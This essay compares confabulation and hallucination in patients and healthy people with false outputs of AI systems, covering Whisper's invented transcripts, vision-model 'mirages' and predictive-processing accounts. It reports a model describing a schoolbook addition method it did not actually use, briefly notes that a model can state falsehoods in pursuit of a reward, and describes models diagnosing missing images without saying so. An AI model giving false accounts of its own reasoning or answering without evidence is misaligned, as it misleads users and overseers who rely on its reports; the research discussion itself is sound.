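Some psychiatrists prefer to say that language models confabulate rather than hallucinate. In medicine, confabulation means giving a false memory or account without intending to deceive, usually because memory has failed. The term is no better defined than "hallucination". In *Confabulation*, Berlyne (1972) counted it among the words that psychiatrists use widely but define poorly.

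Doctors know confabulation best from Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory loss caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a patient, C, who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s. C was 61 but thought he was 42 and that the year was 1976. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, though his brother was visiting every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job 30 years earlier. His IQ was 90, not far below the 101 doctors estimated for him before the illness.

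### Provoked and spontaneous forms

Clinicians often distinguish provoked confabulations, which come in response to a question or a memory test, from spontaneous ones. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, used a finer division into four forms and looked for each of them in 29 patients with amnesia after brain injury:

| Form | What the patient does | How many patients did it |
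| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusions | Adds many words that weren't on a memorised list | 9 of 27 |
| Momentary confabulation | States a false memory in conversation or in reply to a question | 19 of 19 |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on false memories and is confused about the time, place or situation | 10 of 29 |
| Fantastic confabulation | Tells wildly implausible stories | 1 of 29 |

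A chatbot that answers a question with an invented fact most resembles a patient with momentary confabulations, but the best-supported theory of confabulation concerns the patients who act on their false memories.

### Why patients confabulate

That theory comes from Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*. Schnider proposes that the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the underside of the frontal lobes, filters out memories that have nothing to do with the present. It does this within about 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises what the memories are about. If the filter fails, the person feels that an old routine still applies. One of his patients, a young lawyer with a brain inflammation, searched desperately for her files because she was sure that a court was expecting her.

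To test the filter, researchers show patients a long series of pictures and ask them to point out repeats. About an hour later they show the same pictures in a new order, and patients must point out only the repeats within this second run. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity no longer helps. The score is

$$\text{confusion} = \frac{\text{false alarms}_2}{\text{hits}_2} - \frac{\text{false alarms}_1}{\text{hits}_1}$$

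where the numbers refer to the two runs. Someone with 2 false alarms and 40 hits in the first run, then 20 false alarms and 35 hits in the second, has a score of 0.52. That was also the average for the ten patients in Nahum and colleagues' study who acted on their confabulations. The other patients averaged 0.18. This is a large difference for patients who all had severe amnesia, but Schnider himself says that a failed filter explains only a small share of momentary confabulations.

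In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) also attribute confabulation to confusion about time, but they apply this explanation to every form. In their view, patients mistake habits and repeated events for particular events. For example, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, asked how her illness began, said she had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. Bizarre stories made up less than 5% of the confabulations in their studies.

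A different theory holds that patients fail to check what they retrieve. Moscovitch's main example in *Confabulation* is HW, a 61-year-old man with extensive frontal damage who said he had been married for four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW laughed and said he and his wife had adopted them. He had actually been married for over 30 years. Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation and the adoption a secondary one, produced to reconcile the first answer with the facts. He argues that remembering requires a deliberate search and then a check of the result, and that confabulation occurs when the search returns something false and the check fails. The secondary confabulation closely resembles what ChatGPT and GPT-4 did when they supported a wrong answer with further false claims.

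The oldest explanation is that patients fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Nahum and colleagues tested this by asking 25 of their patients 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as who Princess Lolita is and where Bleumont is. Since there is no answer to remember, any answer fills a gap. Only five patients invented answers, 15 in total across 375 questions, or 4%.

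Patients who invented answers confabulated more on a general questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But only 15 patients completed both tests, and 11 of them invented nothing. The correlation depends heavily on one man, the fantastic confabulator, who said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. Without him, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.3. Gap-filling may contribute to some patients' confabulations, but the evidence that it causes most of them is weak. Moscovitch also notes that when these patients can't answer a question correctly, they most often give no answer.

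### False memories and invented reasons in healthy people

People with healthy brains also misremember. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked about the cars' speed. Students who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated about 40 miles per hour on average, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated about 32. In a second experiment with 150 students, one group was asked the question with "smashed", another with "hit", and a third was not asked about speed. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked whether the students had seen any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third.

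People can produce false memories without a leading question. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read students lists of related words, each of which left out an obvious word. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". In their first experiment, students recalled the missing word 40% of the time. A rough sense of the list's topic seems to have been enough to produce the missing word.

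Healthy people also give false explanations of their own choices. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, discussed in Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair furthest to the right, but explained their choice by features such as softness or colour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have no access to the process behind such a choice, so they give whatever reason seems plausible. Bortolotti considers two other readings. The position might have made one pair look brighter, in which case the explanation is accurate but based on a false belief. Or shoppers might have taken "why?" as a request to justify the choice, not to say what caused it.

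Experiments on split-brain patients make it easier to rule out that the person knew the real reason. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, so that his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then picked a related picture with each hand. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it had no access to the likely reason for choosing the shovel.

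Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which they had traced the features for familiar names. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

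The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations of it, but learned to add in another way during training. Like the shoppers, it gave an explanation that was plausible in general but false in this case. Bortolotti's last reading also applies here, because the model may have answered as if asked how one does such a sum. This is still one of the closest parallels between people and models, and it involves no gap in memory. It fits the philosopher William Hirstein's broad definition of confabulation, which Bortolotti reports as an ill-grounded claim that people make without realising it is ill-grounded.

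### The case for renaming model hallucinations

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience and that language models have none, so the usual word suggests a kind of consciousness for which there is no evidence. De Boer and colleagues agree about models that produce only text. This is the strongest part of the case, since clinical definitions of hallucination require something like perception. But it does not show that "confabulation" is the right replacement, because "fabrication" would avoid the problem just as well.

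The case for the word starts from the claim that models, like confabulating patients, fill gaps with something plausible. This fairly describes a model that invents a birthday missing from its training text. Models also often go wrong about facts they have stored, as GPT-5 did when it failed to recall facts that it could supply in another context. This is a common objection to the comparison, but patients often do the same. Moscovitch argues that confabulation is mainly a failure of retrieval, because it also affects memories that patients formed long before their injury. HW, for example, could describe his wedding in some detail in other interviews.

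A more serious difference is that patients mostly confabulate about episodic memories, which are memories of events in their own lives, such as HW's wedding. A language model may have stored facts about a scientist's papers, but it has no personal past to misremember. De Boer and colleagues accept this, and say that a model's "memory gaps" are limits of its training data or of what its parameters encode.

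The next premise is that neither patients nor models intend to deceive. This seems right for an invented birthday, although a model can state a falsehood in pursuit of a reward. But patients also believe what they say. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, write of their "great feelings of rightness". Of the ten patients in Nahum and colleagues' study who acted on their false memories, five repeatedly tried to leave the hospital to go to work. It is hard to find anything comparable in DeepSeek-V3's three different answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, or in ChatGPT's ability to recognise most of its own false claims when asked about them separately.

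De Boer and colleagues also point out that leading questions mislead both people and models. If a user writes "Explain why vaccines cause autism", a model may accept the false premise, much as the word "smashed" led students to remember broken glass. This likeness concerns healthy memory at least as much as confabulation. HW rejected the interviewer's suggestion that he had been married for over 30 years. The effects also differ in how long they last. Loftus and Palmer found their effect a week after asking the leading question, whereas a misleading prompt normally doesn't change a model's parameters or affect anyone else's conversation.

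Smith and colleagues also suggest that a language model resembles the brain's left hemisphere when damage to the right has left it unchecked, and that human oversight could take the place of the right. They present this openly as a metaphor, and it is a poor guide to the causes of confabulation. Moscovitch reports that frontal damage on the right may be especially important, but several of Nahum and colleagues' patients confabulated after damage on the left. The split-brain patient doesn't settle the matter either. His left hemisphere invented a reason when it lacked information, but the right hemisphere usually can't speak, so researchers can't easily find out whether it would do the same.

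Smith and colleagues also suggest that models probably confabulate because they choose words partly by chance. But a model can state falsehoods even at a temperature of zero, when it always chooses the most probable next word.

How well "confabulation" fits depends on the definition. Bortolotti quotes one by Max Coltheart and Martha Turner that covers anyone who can't answer a question but, with no intention to deceive, gives an answer instead of saying "I don't know". This definition fits the chatbots' answers about PGGB very well, but the narrower one, a false memory that a patient sincerely believes, does not. The new name also wouldn't cover everything that people now call model hallucination. De Boer and colleagues exclude errors that a model learned from its training data, which they regard as misinformation. Language model researchers have already given "confabulation" two conflicting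 technical senses, so changing the name wouldn't end the confusion.

### Are the two formally the same?

De Boer and colleagues limit the likeness mainly to behaviour. Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, makes a much stronger claim, that the parallel between Korsakoff confabulation and model hallucination is "not metaphorical" but formal. His paper is part of a series on computer networks. It argues that file synchronisation, email, human memory and language models all fail because they commit to each change without checking back. A formal match would require a precise rule for pairing the parts of one system with the parts of the other, so that the relations between them also match. Borrill instead compares five properties:

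| Property | Korsakoff patient | Language model | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the falsehood arises | Filling gaps from general knowledge | Predicting one token at a time | Not shown |
| Order in time | Forward only, with no review of past events | Forward only | Loosely |
| Confidence | The patient believes the memory | The text is fluent and confident | No |
| Checking | Needs a caregiver | Needs a fact-checker | Partly |
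| Root cause | Damage to the hippocampus | Design of the network | No |

The first row pairs two different things. A model predicts one token at a time whether it is right or wrong, so predicting this way can't be what distinguishes a hallucination. C's confabulation about his job was a real memory from the wrong decade rather than a gap filled from general knowledge.

A model can't revise a token once it has produced it, but it can correct itself in later text. Patients can correct themselves too. When asked his age, HW said, "I'm 40, 42, pardon me, 62." Healthy people also speak one word after another, so producing words in sequence isn't specific to confabulation or to model hallucination.

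The row on confidence compares a patient's belief with a model's style of writing. As for checking, patients often need someone else to correct them, and HW stuck to his story even after agreeing that it sounded a little strange. Models depend less on outside help, because comparing two of a model's answers to the same question can catch many of its errors.

The last row is wrong about the patients. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 cases of confabulation, none of which had damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. They also say that people who have lost the hippocampus on both sides don't confabulate at all. Schnider disputes that, but he too finds that confabulating patients often have no hippocampal damage. C's brain scan showed shrinkage of the frontal lobes.

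Loss of memory isn't enough to cause confabulation either. Another of Kopelman's patients confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but stopped within a month. Two months later her memory score was still below 50, on a scale where the average is 100, although her IQ was 115. Even if Borrill were right about the hippocampus, the causes in his table would still differ between patients and models. The remaining likeness is in behaviour, since both patients and models can state a falsehood confidently and fail to catch it.

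### A person's made-up answers as comparison data

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) directly compares false answers from a person and from models. One English speaker with no expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, on subjects such as programming, medicine and finance. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, for example, the person might say that it corrects misfolded proteins instead of cutting DNA. Marín also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, and took 500 more examples from HaluEval, an older collection of falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote on request.

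He then used sentence encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. He counted a false answer as detected if the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one was. Chance would give 50%. The ranges cover four encoders:

| Source of the false answers | Detected | Similarity to the correct answers (1 is the maximum) |
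| --- | --- | --- |
| The person | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

The person's answers were about as hard to detect as Claude's, and both were much harder to detect than the older examples. A method that does well on HaluEval may therefore be recognising the style of those examples more than their falsehood. The person's errors were much easier to detect in subjects that call for explanations (88%) than in subjects where answers follow a fixed template (57%), because a wrong detail in a familiar template barely changes the wording.

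This is a useful test of detection methods, but it gives little evidence of whether people and models confabulate alike. Claude wrote its false answers because Marín told it to, so they weren't hallucinations. The person was not a patient and may well have known that many of the answers were guesses, whereas C and HW believed what they said. Although the detection rates were equal, Claude's answers were closer to the truth in wording. A better comparison would put the same questions to patients who confabulate and to models that are trying to answer correctly. Nahum and colleagues' questions about princess Lolita and Bleumont would suit both.

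## Speech and image models that report what is not in the input

A program that transcribes speech reports what someone said in a recording, and one that describes photographs reports what they show. Anyone can check these reports against the input. A chatbot that invents a birthday has no such input to misread. Speech and image programs are the closest machine parallel to perceptual hallucination because they can report words or objects that are not in the input. De Boer and colleagues therefore think "hallucination" fits speech recognition better than it fits text-only models, for which they prefer "confabulation". They use "hallucination" to describe what the system does, not any experience.

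### How Whisper turns sound into text

The best-studied example is Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its training on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts. Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. It converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of frequencies contains at each moment. A network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into lists of numbers. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, using those numbers and the text it has already written.

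Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It assigns each token a probability

$$p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}, \text{audio})$$

which is the formula for a text model with the audio added. Knowing which words tend to follow which helps the decoder when a passing truck drowns out a word. It also lets the decoder write a fluent sentence with very little help from the audio.

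Whisper has a special token for segments without speech, but Radford and colleagues found that the token's probability alone was not a reliable enough sign of silence. Their software therefore treats a segment as silent if the token's probability is above 0.6 and the words Whisper would otherwise write have an average log probability below −1, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.37 per token. Whisper could still write a stock phrase for a silent segment, because the phrase's words are easy to predict and their average log probability could be above −1.

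Larger versions of Whisper confused similar-sounding words less often, but they still got stuck in loops or wrote text unrelated to the audio. Radford and colleagues call such errors "decidedly non-human/perceptual".

### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" both times, a small transcription error. The first transcript then continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second with instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash.

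The researchers searched for invented text by selecting clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checking them by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 clips (1.4%) and 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%). Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses a clip if Whisper invents the same text twice.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Another 8% suggested a false authority, for example by thanking viewers or directing them to a website. (Some transcripts had more than one kind of harm.)

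Pauses in speech seem to make Whisper more likely to invent text, but they can't be the main reason that it does so for one clip and not another. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. But within each group, the clips with invented text were only slightly more silent than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the others). In the study's statistical model, an increase in silence from 15% to 41% raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, while ten more spoken words raise them by about 75%.

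When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through Whisper again in December 2023, it invented text for only 12. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable for any of the clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they had chosen these clips for Whisper's failures, and other systems might have failed on different ones.

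### Writing words for noise

Later studies used recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested a newer version, Whisper large-v3, on such recordings. The model produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text was often a stock acknowledgment or a phrase typical of subtitles. Because the same phrases recur so often, the 2025 paper compiled them into a "Bag of Hallucinations" for filtering them out.

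Speech systems other than Whisper also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several newer systems on noise, and three (Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR) wrote text for 25–29% of the files. A system the researchers had trained to account for uncertainty in the signal wrote text for only 4.5%, though on recordings they had compiled themselves. Whisper's errors may also spread, because developers use its transcripts to train other systems, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

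Part of the fault seems to lie in how the decoder uses the encoder's output. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the encoder's activity contains information about whether Whisper will hallucinate. By changing that activity, they reduced the share of non-speech recordings for which large-v3 wrote text from 87% to 27%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. (The starting rate is more than twice the 40.3% from the earlier test, so these rates clearly depend on the recordings.)

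### Whisper and the voices people hear

De Boer and colleagues list several ways in which Whisper's inventions resemble the voices that people hear:

| Likeness | Voices that people hear | Whisper's inventions | Likely reason in Whisper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile content | Abuse, threats and criticism are common | Some are violent or offensive | Training data |
| Repetition | The same insults, commands and themes recur | Words or phrases loop | Each word depends on the words already written |
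| Change of language | Bilingual people may hear voices in either language | Some are in other languages, even when the user has specified English | Training data in nearly 100 languages |
| Weak signals | More common with hearing loss | More common with noise and pauses | Too little evidence from the audio |

The similarity in hostility between Whisper's inventions and human hallucinations is weaker than it seems. De Boer and colleagues report that 19% of Whisper's inventions were about physical violence or death, but that figure, from Koenecke and colleagues, also includes sexual innuendo and stereotypes. Most of the inventions weren't harmful. De Boer and colleagues themselves attribute the hostile ones to patterns in the training data, since nothing in Whisper corresponds to feeling threatened.

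An early fault in Whisper is the clearest evidence that training data can shape what a model invents. Whisper tended to add plausible but wrong names for the speakers, because many of its training transcripts named them. Radford and colleagues removed the fault by briefly training Whisper on transcripts without speakers' names. Phrases such as "Thanks for watching" probably come from video subtitles in the training data. Koenecke and colleagues support this with a report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos, but this use doesn't show that Whisper was trained on video subtitles.

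Repetition in human hallucinations and repetition in Whisper's output have little in common beyond the word. A person may hear the same insult for years, whereas Whisper repeats a phrase within one transcript because writing it once makes the model more likely to write it again.

Training data alone doesn't explain the effect of weak signals. De Boer and colleagues cite a study in which each decibel of hearing loss multiplied the odds of hallucinating by 1.02, so a loss of 30 decibels would multiply them by about 1.8. In the checkerboard experiment, too, people who heard voices differed from others only when the tone was faint or absent. But most people with hearing loss never hear voices, while Whisper can produce text for a large share of silent or noisy recordings.

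### Answering without the picture

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. An encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the question. Because the language model has learned from a lot of text, it can often guess the answer from the question alone. It might report a fork on a dinner table when the photograph shows none. Researchers call this error object hallucination.

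One way to detect such guessing is to show a model something that contradicts what it has learned. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed models pictures of 91 familiar animals, each with one extra leg, and asked the models to count the legs. *CounterCount* (2026), a similar test, cites several studies in which models gave the expected answer even though the picture supported a different one.

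In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that they never supplied, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. Leading models at the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image in over 60% of cases on average, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers added instructions commonly used in tests of models' vision, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

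Asadi and colleagues call these answers mirages. They use "hallucination" for invented details in an otherwise sound answer, whereas in a mirage the model invents the whole input. The mirage is closer to a hallucination in the clinical sense, because the model describes an X-ray without any stimulus. Misdescribing a real X-ray is more like an illusion.

The mirages also differed from typical images because they showed disease far more often than normal results. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without providing any images. Heart attack and skin cancer were among the common answers. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might therefore diagnose melanoma without mentioning that the photograph was missing.

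Models respond to a blank or irrelevant picture much as they do to no picture. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found mirage rates of 57–75%. They reduced this to 7.5% by having a separate vision network check, before the answer was released, whether the picture matched the question.

Mirages can also be correct, which makes them hard to notice. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests of vision, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. Some of that is chance, because one of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% on it with the images could keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The researchers gave a better demonstration by training a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. It could only have used patterns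 in the wording, yet on new questions from the same collection it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found instead that every model fell to near chance without an image, so how well a model can do on words alone evidently depends on the test. Most models still stayed well above chance when the researchers covered much of the picture or added heavy noise.

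### Weak evidence or unused evidence

These errors seem to fit the rule that expectation outweighs sensory evidence when that evidence is weak. But a model that ignored pictures would also give the expected answer to a question about a blurred picture. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to vary the picture's quality and see whether its influence on the model's answers varies too.

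Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested four open models on 2,765 questions. Each question came with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the picture showed a blue one. They blurred the picture to six different degrees, replaced anywhere from none to all of the passage's words with random ones, and tested every combination of blur and word replacement.

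They first measured each model's preference between the two answers with only the passage, with only the picture, and with neither. From these they predicted its preference when it had both:

$$\text{log-odds of the passage's answer} = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here e_T and e_V are the strength of the evidence from the passage and the picture, and π₀ is the model's preference before it receives either. The weights β_T and β_V allow a model to rely too much or too little on one source. Suppose both weights are 1, π₀ is 0.5 in favour of "grey", the passage adds 1.5, and the clear picture subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.27. If blurring reduces the picture's contribution to −1, the total becomes 1 and the probability rises to 0.73.

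The researchers set the weights using only cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the cases in which both were. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each rule explained, where 1 is perfect:

| Rule | Variation explained in the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Follow whichever source gives the more confident answer | 0.45–0.61 |
| Add the evidence, with both weights fixed at 1 | 0.48–0.72 |
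| Add the evidence, with a separate weight for each source | 0.69–0.86 |

So these models use the picture, and its influence declines gradually as it becomes less clear. The formula has the same form as the one for human perception, with an extra source of evidence. It also explains why a model that gives visual evidence more weight may still follow the text, since the text may be the stronger evidence.

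However, the experiment leaves mirages largely unexplained because it compares only two answers. Without an image, e_V is zero, so the formula reduces to the model's prior preference. This can explain which fracture the model names, but not why it reports seeing one when it could report that the image is missing. The strong-prior account has a similar problem with people who hallucinate after losing their sight.

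Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested more directly when a model answers and when it declines. They gave the medical model MedGemma the option of saying "I don't know" and selected images that it had classified correctly and confidently. They then degraded each image in 14 steps, ending with a black rectangle. At the point where the model did no better overall than it would have by always giving the same answer, it still answered in 16–100% of cases, depending on the type of image and the type of damage. Some of those images may still have contained evidence for the answer, because the researchers defined this point by the model's overall performance, not by what each image still showed. But the wide range suggests that the model doesn't reliably decline as evidence is lost.

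*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced the mirage rate of ten models from 45–88% to 3–18% through training. The trained models no longer described blank images, and most of the remaining mirages involved a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about. The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images. Like invented facts in text models, mirages therefore seem to involve the decision to answer as well as the balance between expectation and evidence.

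Expectation may sometimes override good evidence. Asadi and colleagues took a multiple-choice test on microscope images and removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. These questions were probably harder than average, but difficulty alone shouldn't push a score below chance. The score was probably this low because the wording still led the model to the same wrong answers it gave without the images.

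### Pictures made to resemble hallucinations

DeepDream, which the Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev developed in 2015, makes pictures look hallucinatory on purpose. It uses a network that has learned to recognise objects in photographs. The user chooses one layer of the network, and the program repeatedly changes the picture to increase that layer's response:

new picture = old picture + step × change that most increases the response

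The network itself stays the same. If the chosen layer responds to dogs, for instance, dog-like shapes gradually appear in the clouds. These shapes come from what the network learned while training to recognise objects, and *Beyond the reducing valve* emphasises that nobody draws them.

Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, applied this to panoramic video of a university campus and showed it to people through a virtual-reality headset. They called the system the Hallucination Machine. Twelve people rated the altered video as stranger, more vivid and more full of patterns than the original. The researchers compared these ratings with those from an earlier study of people who had taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. They found the drug experience more intense but broadly similar in other respects.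 However, with so few viewers, most of the comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't establish that the experiences were similar. A later study with 52 people, *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, confirmed that such videos raise ratings of altered experience compared with the originals.

The machine did not reproduce the distorted sense of time that people often report on psychedelic drugs. In a second experiment, 22 people watched video while holding down a button for what they judged to be one, two or four seconds. The altered video did not change the intervals they produced or their impression of how fast time was passing. Strange visions alone therefore don't seem to distort people's sense of time, and the drugs may do so through their wider effects on the brain.

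Choosing a lower layer produces lines and geometric patterns, like the simple hallucinations typical of psychedelics, while choosing a higher layer produces animals and objects. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the content of a human hallucination may similarly depend on which level of the visual system a drug or disease affects most.

They compare DeepDream to placing a strong prior on the sensory input, but call the parallel "functional (though not computational)". This kind of network normally passes signals only from the picture upwards. DeepDream sends information back down using a procedure borrowed from training, so it imitates the look of a hallucination without modelling how a brain combines expectation with evidence. The viewers weren't hallucinating, because the dog shapes were on the screen.

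### An illusion that vision networks miss

Artificial networks can also differ from brains by representing images too accurately. After someone watches steady movement in one direction, a stationary object can appear shifted in the opposite direction, even though the image on the retina hasn't changed. Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues tested this illusion in people, monkeys and artificial networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position...* (2026).

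People reported the shift in the object's position. In macaques, the researchers recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects, and found that the encoded position shifted the same way. The artificial networks encoded the object's position accurately but showed no shift, whether they processed single images or video. When the researchers changed the networks' activity the way adaptation changes activity in the monkeys' brains, a similar shift appeared.

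The brain's error comes from adjusting to what it has recently seen. According to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), neuroscientists increasingly regard such errors as signs of efficient processing rather than defects. A slower kind of adjustment may also cause the visions in Charles Bonnet syndrome. A network that doesn't adjust to its recent input would lack both sources of error, even if it reports objects that aren't there, such as forks on an empty table.

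The result may not hold for every video network. An earlier conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, reported that one such network, SlowFast, did show a shift like the monkeys'.

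## The argument that brains and models err alike because both predict

Whisper is more likely to invent words when the sound is poor, and people with hearing loss are more likely to hear voices. Barros and de Boer and colleagues explain such likenesses by the fact that brains and AI models both predict. Neither paper numbers its steps, but the argument is roughly this:

1. Brains perceive by predicting what the senses will report and correcting the prediction when it is wrong.
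2. Language models learn to predict the next token, and they write by making such predictions.
3. Both go wrong when evidence doesn't keep their predictions in check.
4. So human and machine hallucinations are errors of the same kind.

The papers differ on how much follows from the claim that brains and models both predict. Barros sees a "fundamental predictive character" in both, writes of shared mechanisms, and suggests that a system that never hallucinated would never infer or imagine anything. De Boer and colleagues make the narrower, computational claim that both draw inferences under uncertainty. They deny that the two are psychologically equivalent, and say that Whisper shares the logic of prediction without carrying out Bayesian inference. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) presents AI hallucinations as by-products of inference, and feedback as a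 possible way to correct them before the system gives its output.

Barros sorted 75 articles, 35 on people and 40 on AI, into types of hallucination found in both, but did no experiments. Part of the likeness comes from his definition of hallucination, which is broad enough to include mistaken beliefs. One of his human examples is someone who has been misinformed repeatedly and so insists that a war ended in 1920 instead of 1918. Clinicians would call that a false belief, not a hallucination.

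### What each system predicts

In the first premise, "predict" mostly means working out what is there now. Thompson's *Reality is not a controlled hallucination* borrows an example from the philosopher Alva Noë. Someone looking for a flashlight in the dark during a power cut stubs a toe on the furniture. They realize that their prediction about where the furniture is was slightly wrong, so they revise it and carry on.

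A language model predicts which token comes next in a text. The truth matters to that task only as far as it affects what people write. If the text so far is the first half of a conspiracy theory, the best prediction is probably another false sentence, and pretraining penalises a model for predicting a correction instead. When a brain works out where the furniture is, it gains nothing from a false answer. Bayes' rule can describe both tasks, but a system could be excellent at one and bad at the other.

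The two senses of "predict" are more alike when people listen to speech. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), brains and language models both predict the next word, register how unexpected it is when it arrives, and represent words in context. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) likewise proposes that the next word a person hears can serve as an error signal for the brain's prediction.

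It is less clear that brains and models make these predictions in the same way. Researchers often test how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study that followed models through training on 300 billion tokens. The match with brain activity peaked after 2–8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. If shared prediction were the main reason for the match, one would expect the match to keep improving as the models got better at predicting. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds that scientists don't yet understand the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to say what a successful match would look like.

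Models have also become much better than people at predicting words. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes this to their better memory for training examples and for the earlier words of a text. A model may therefore predict a word that surprises a human reader.

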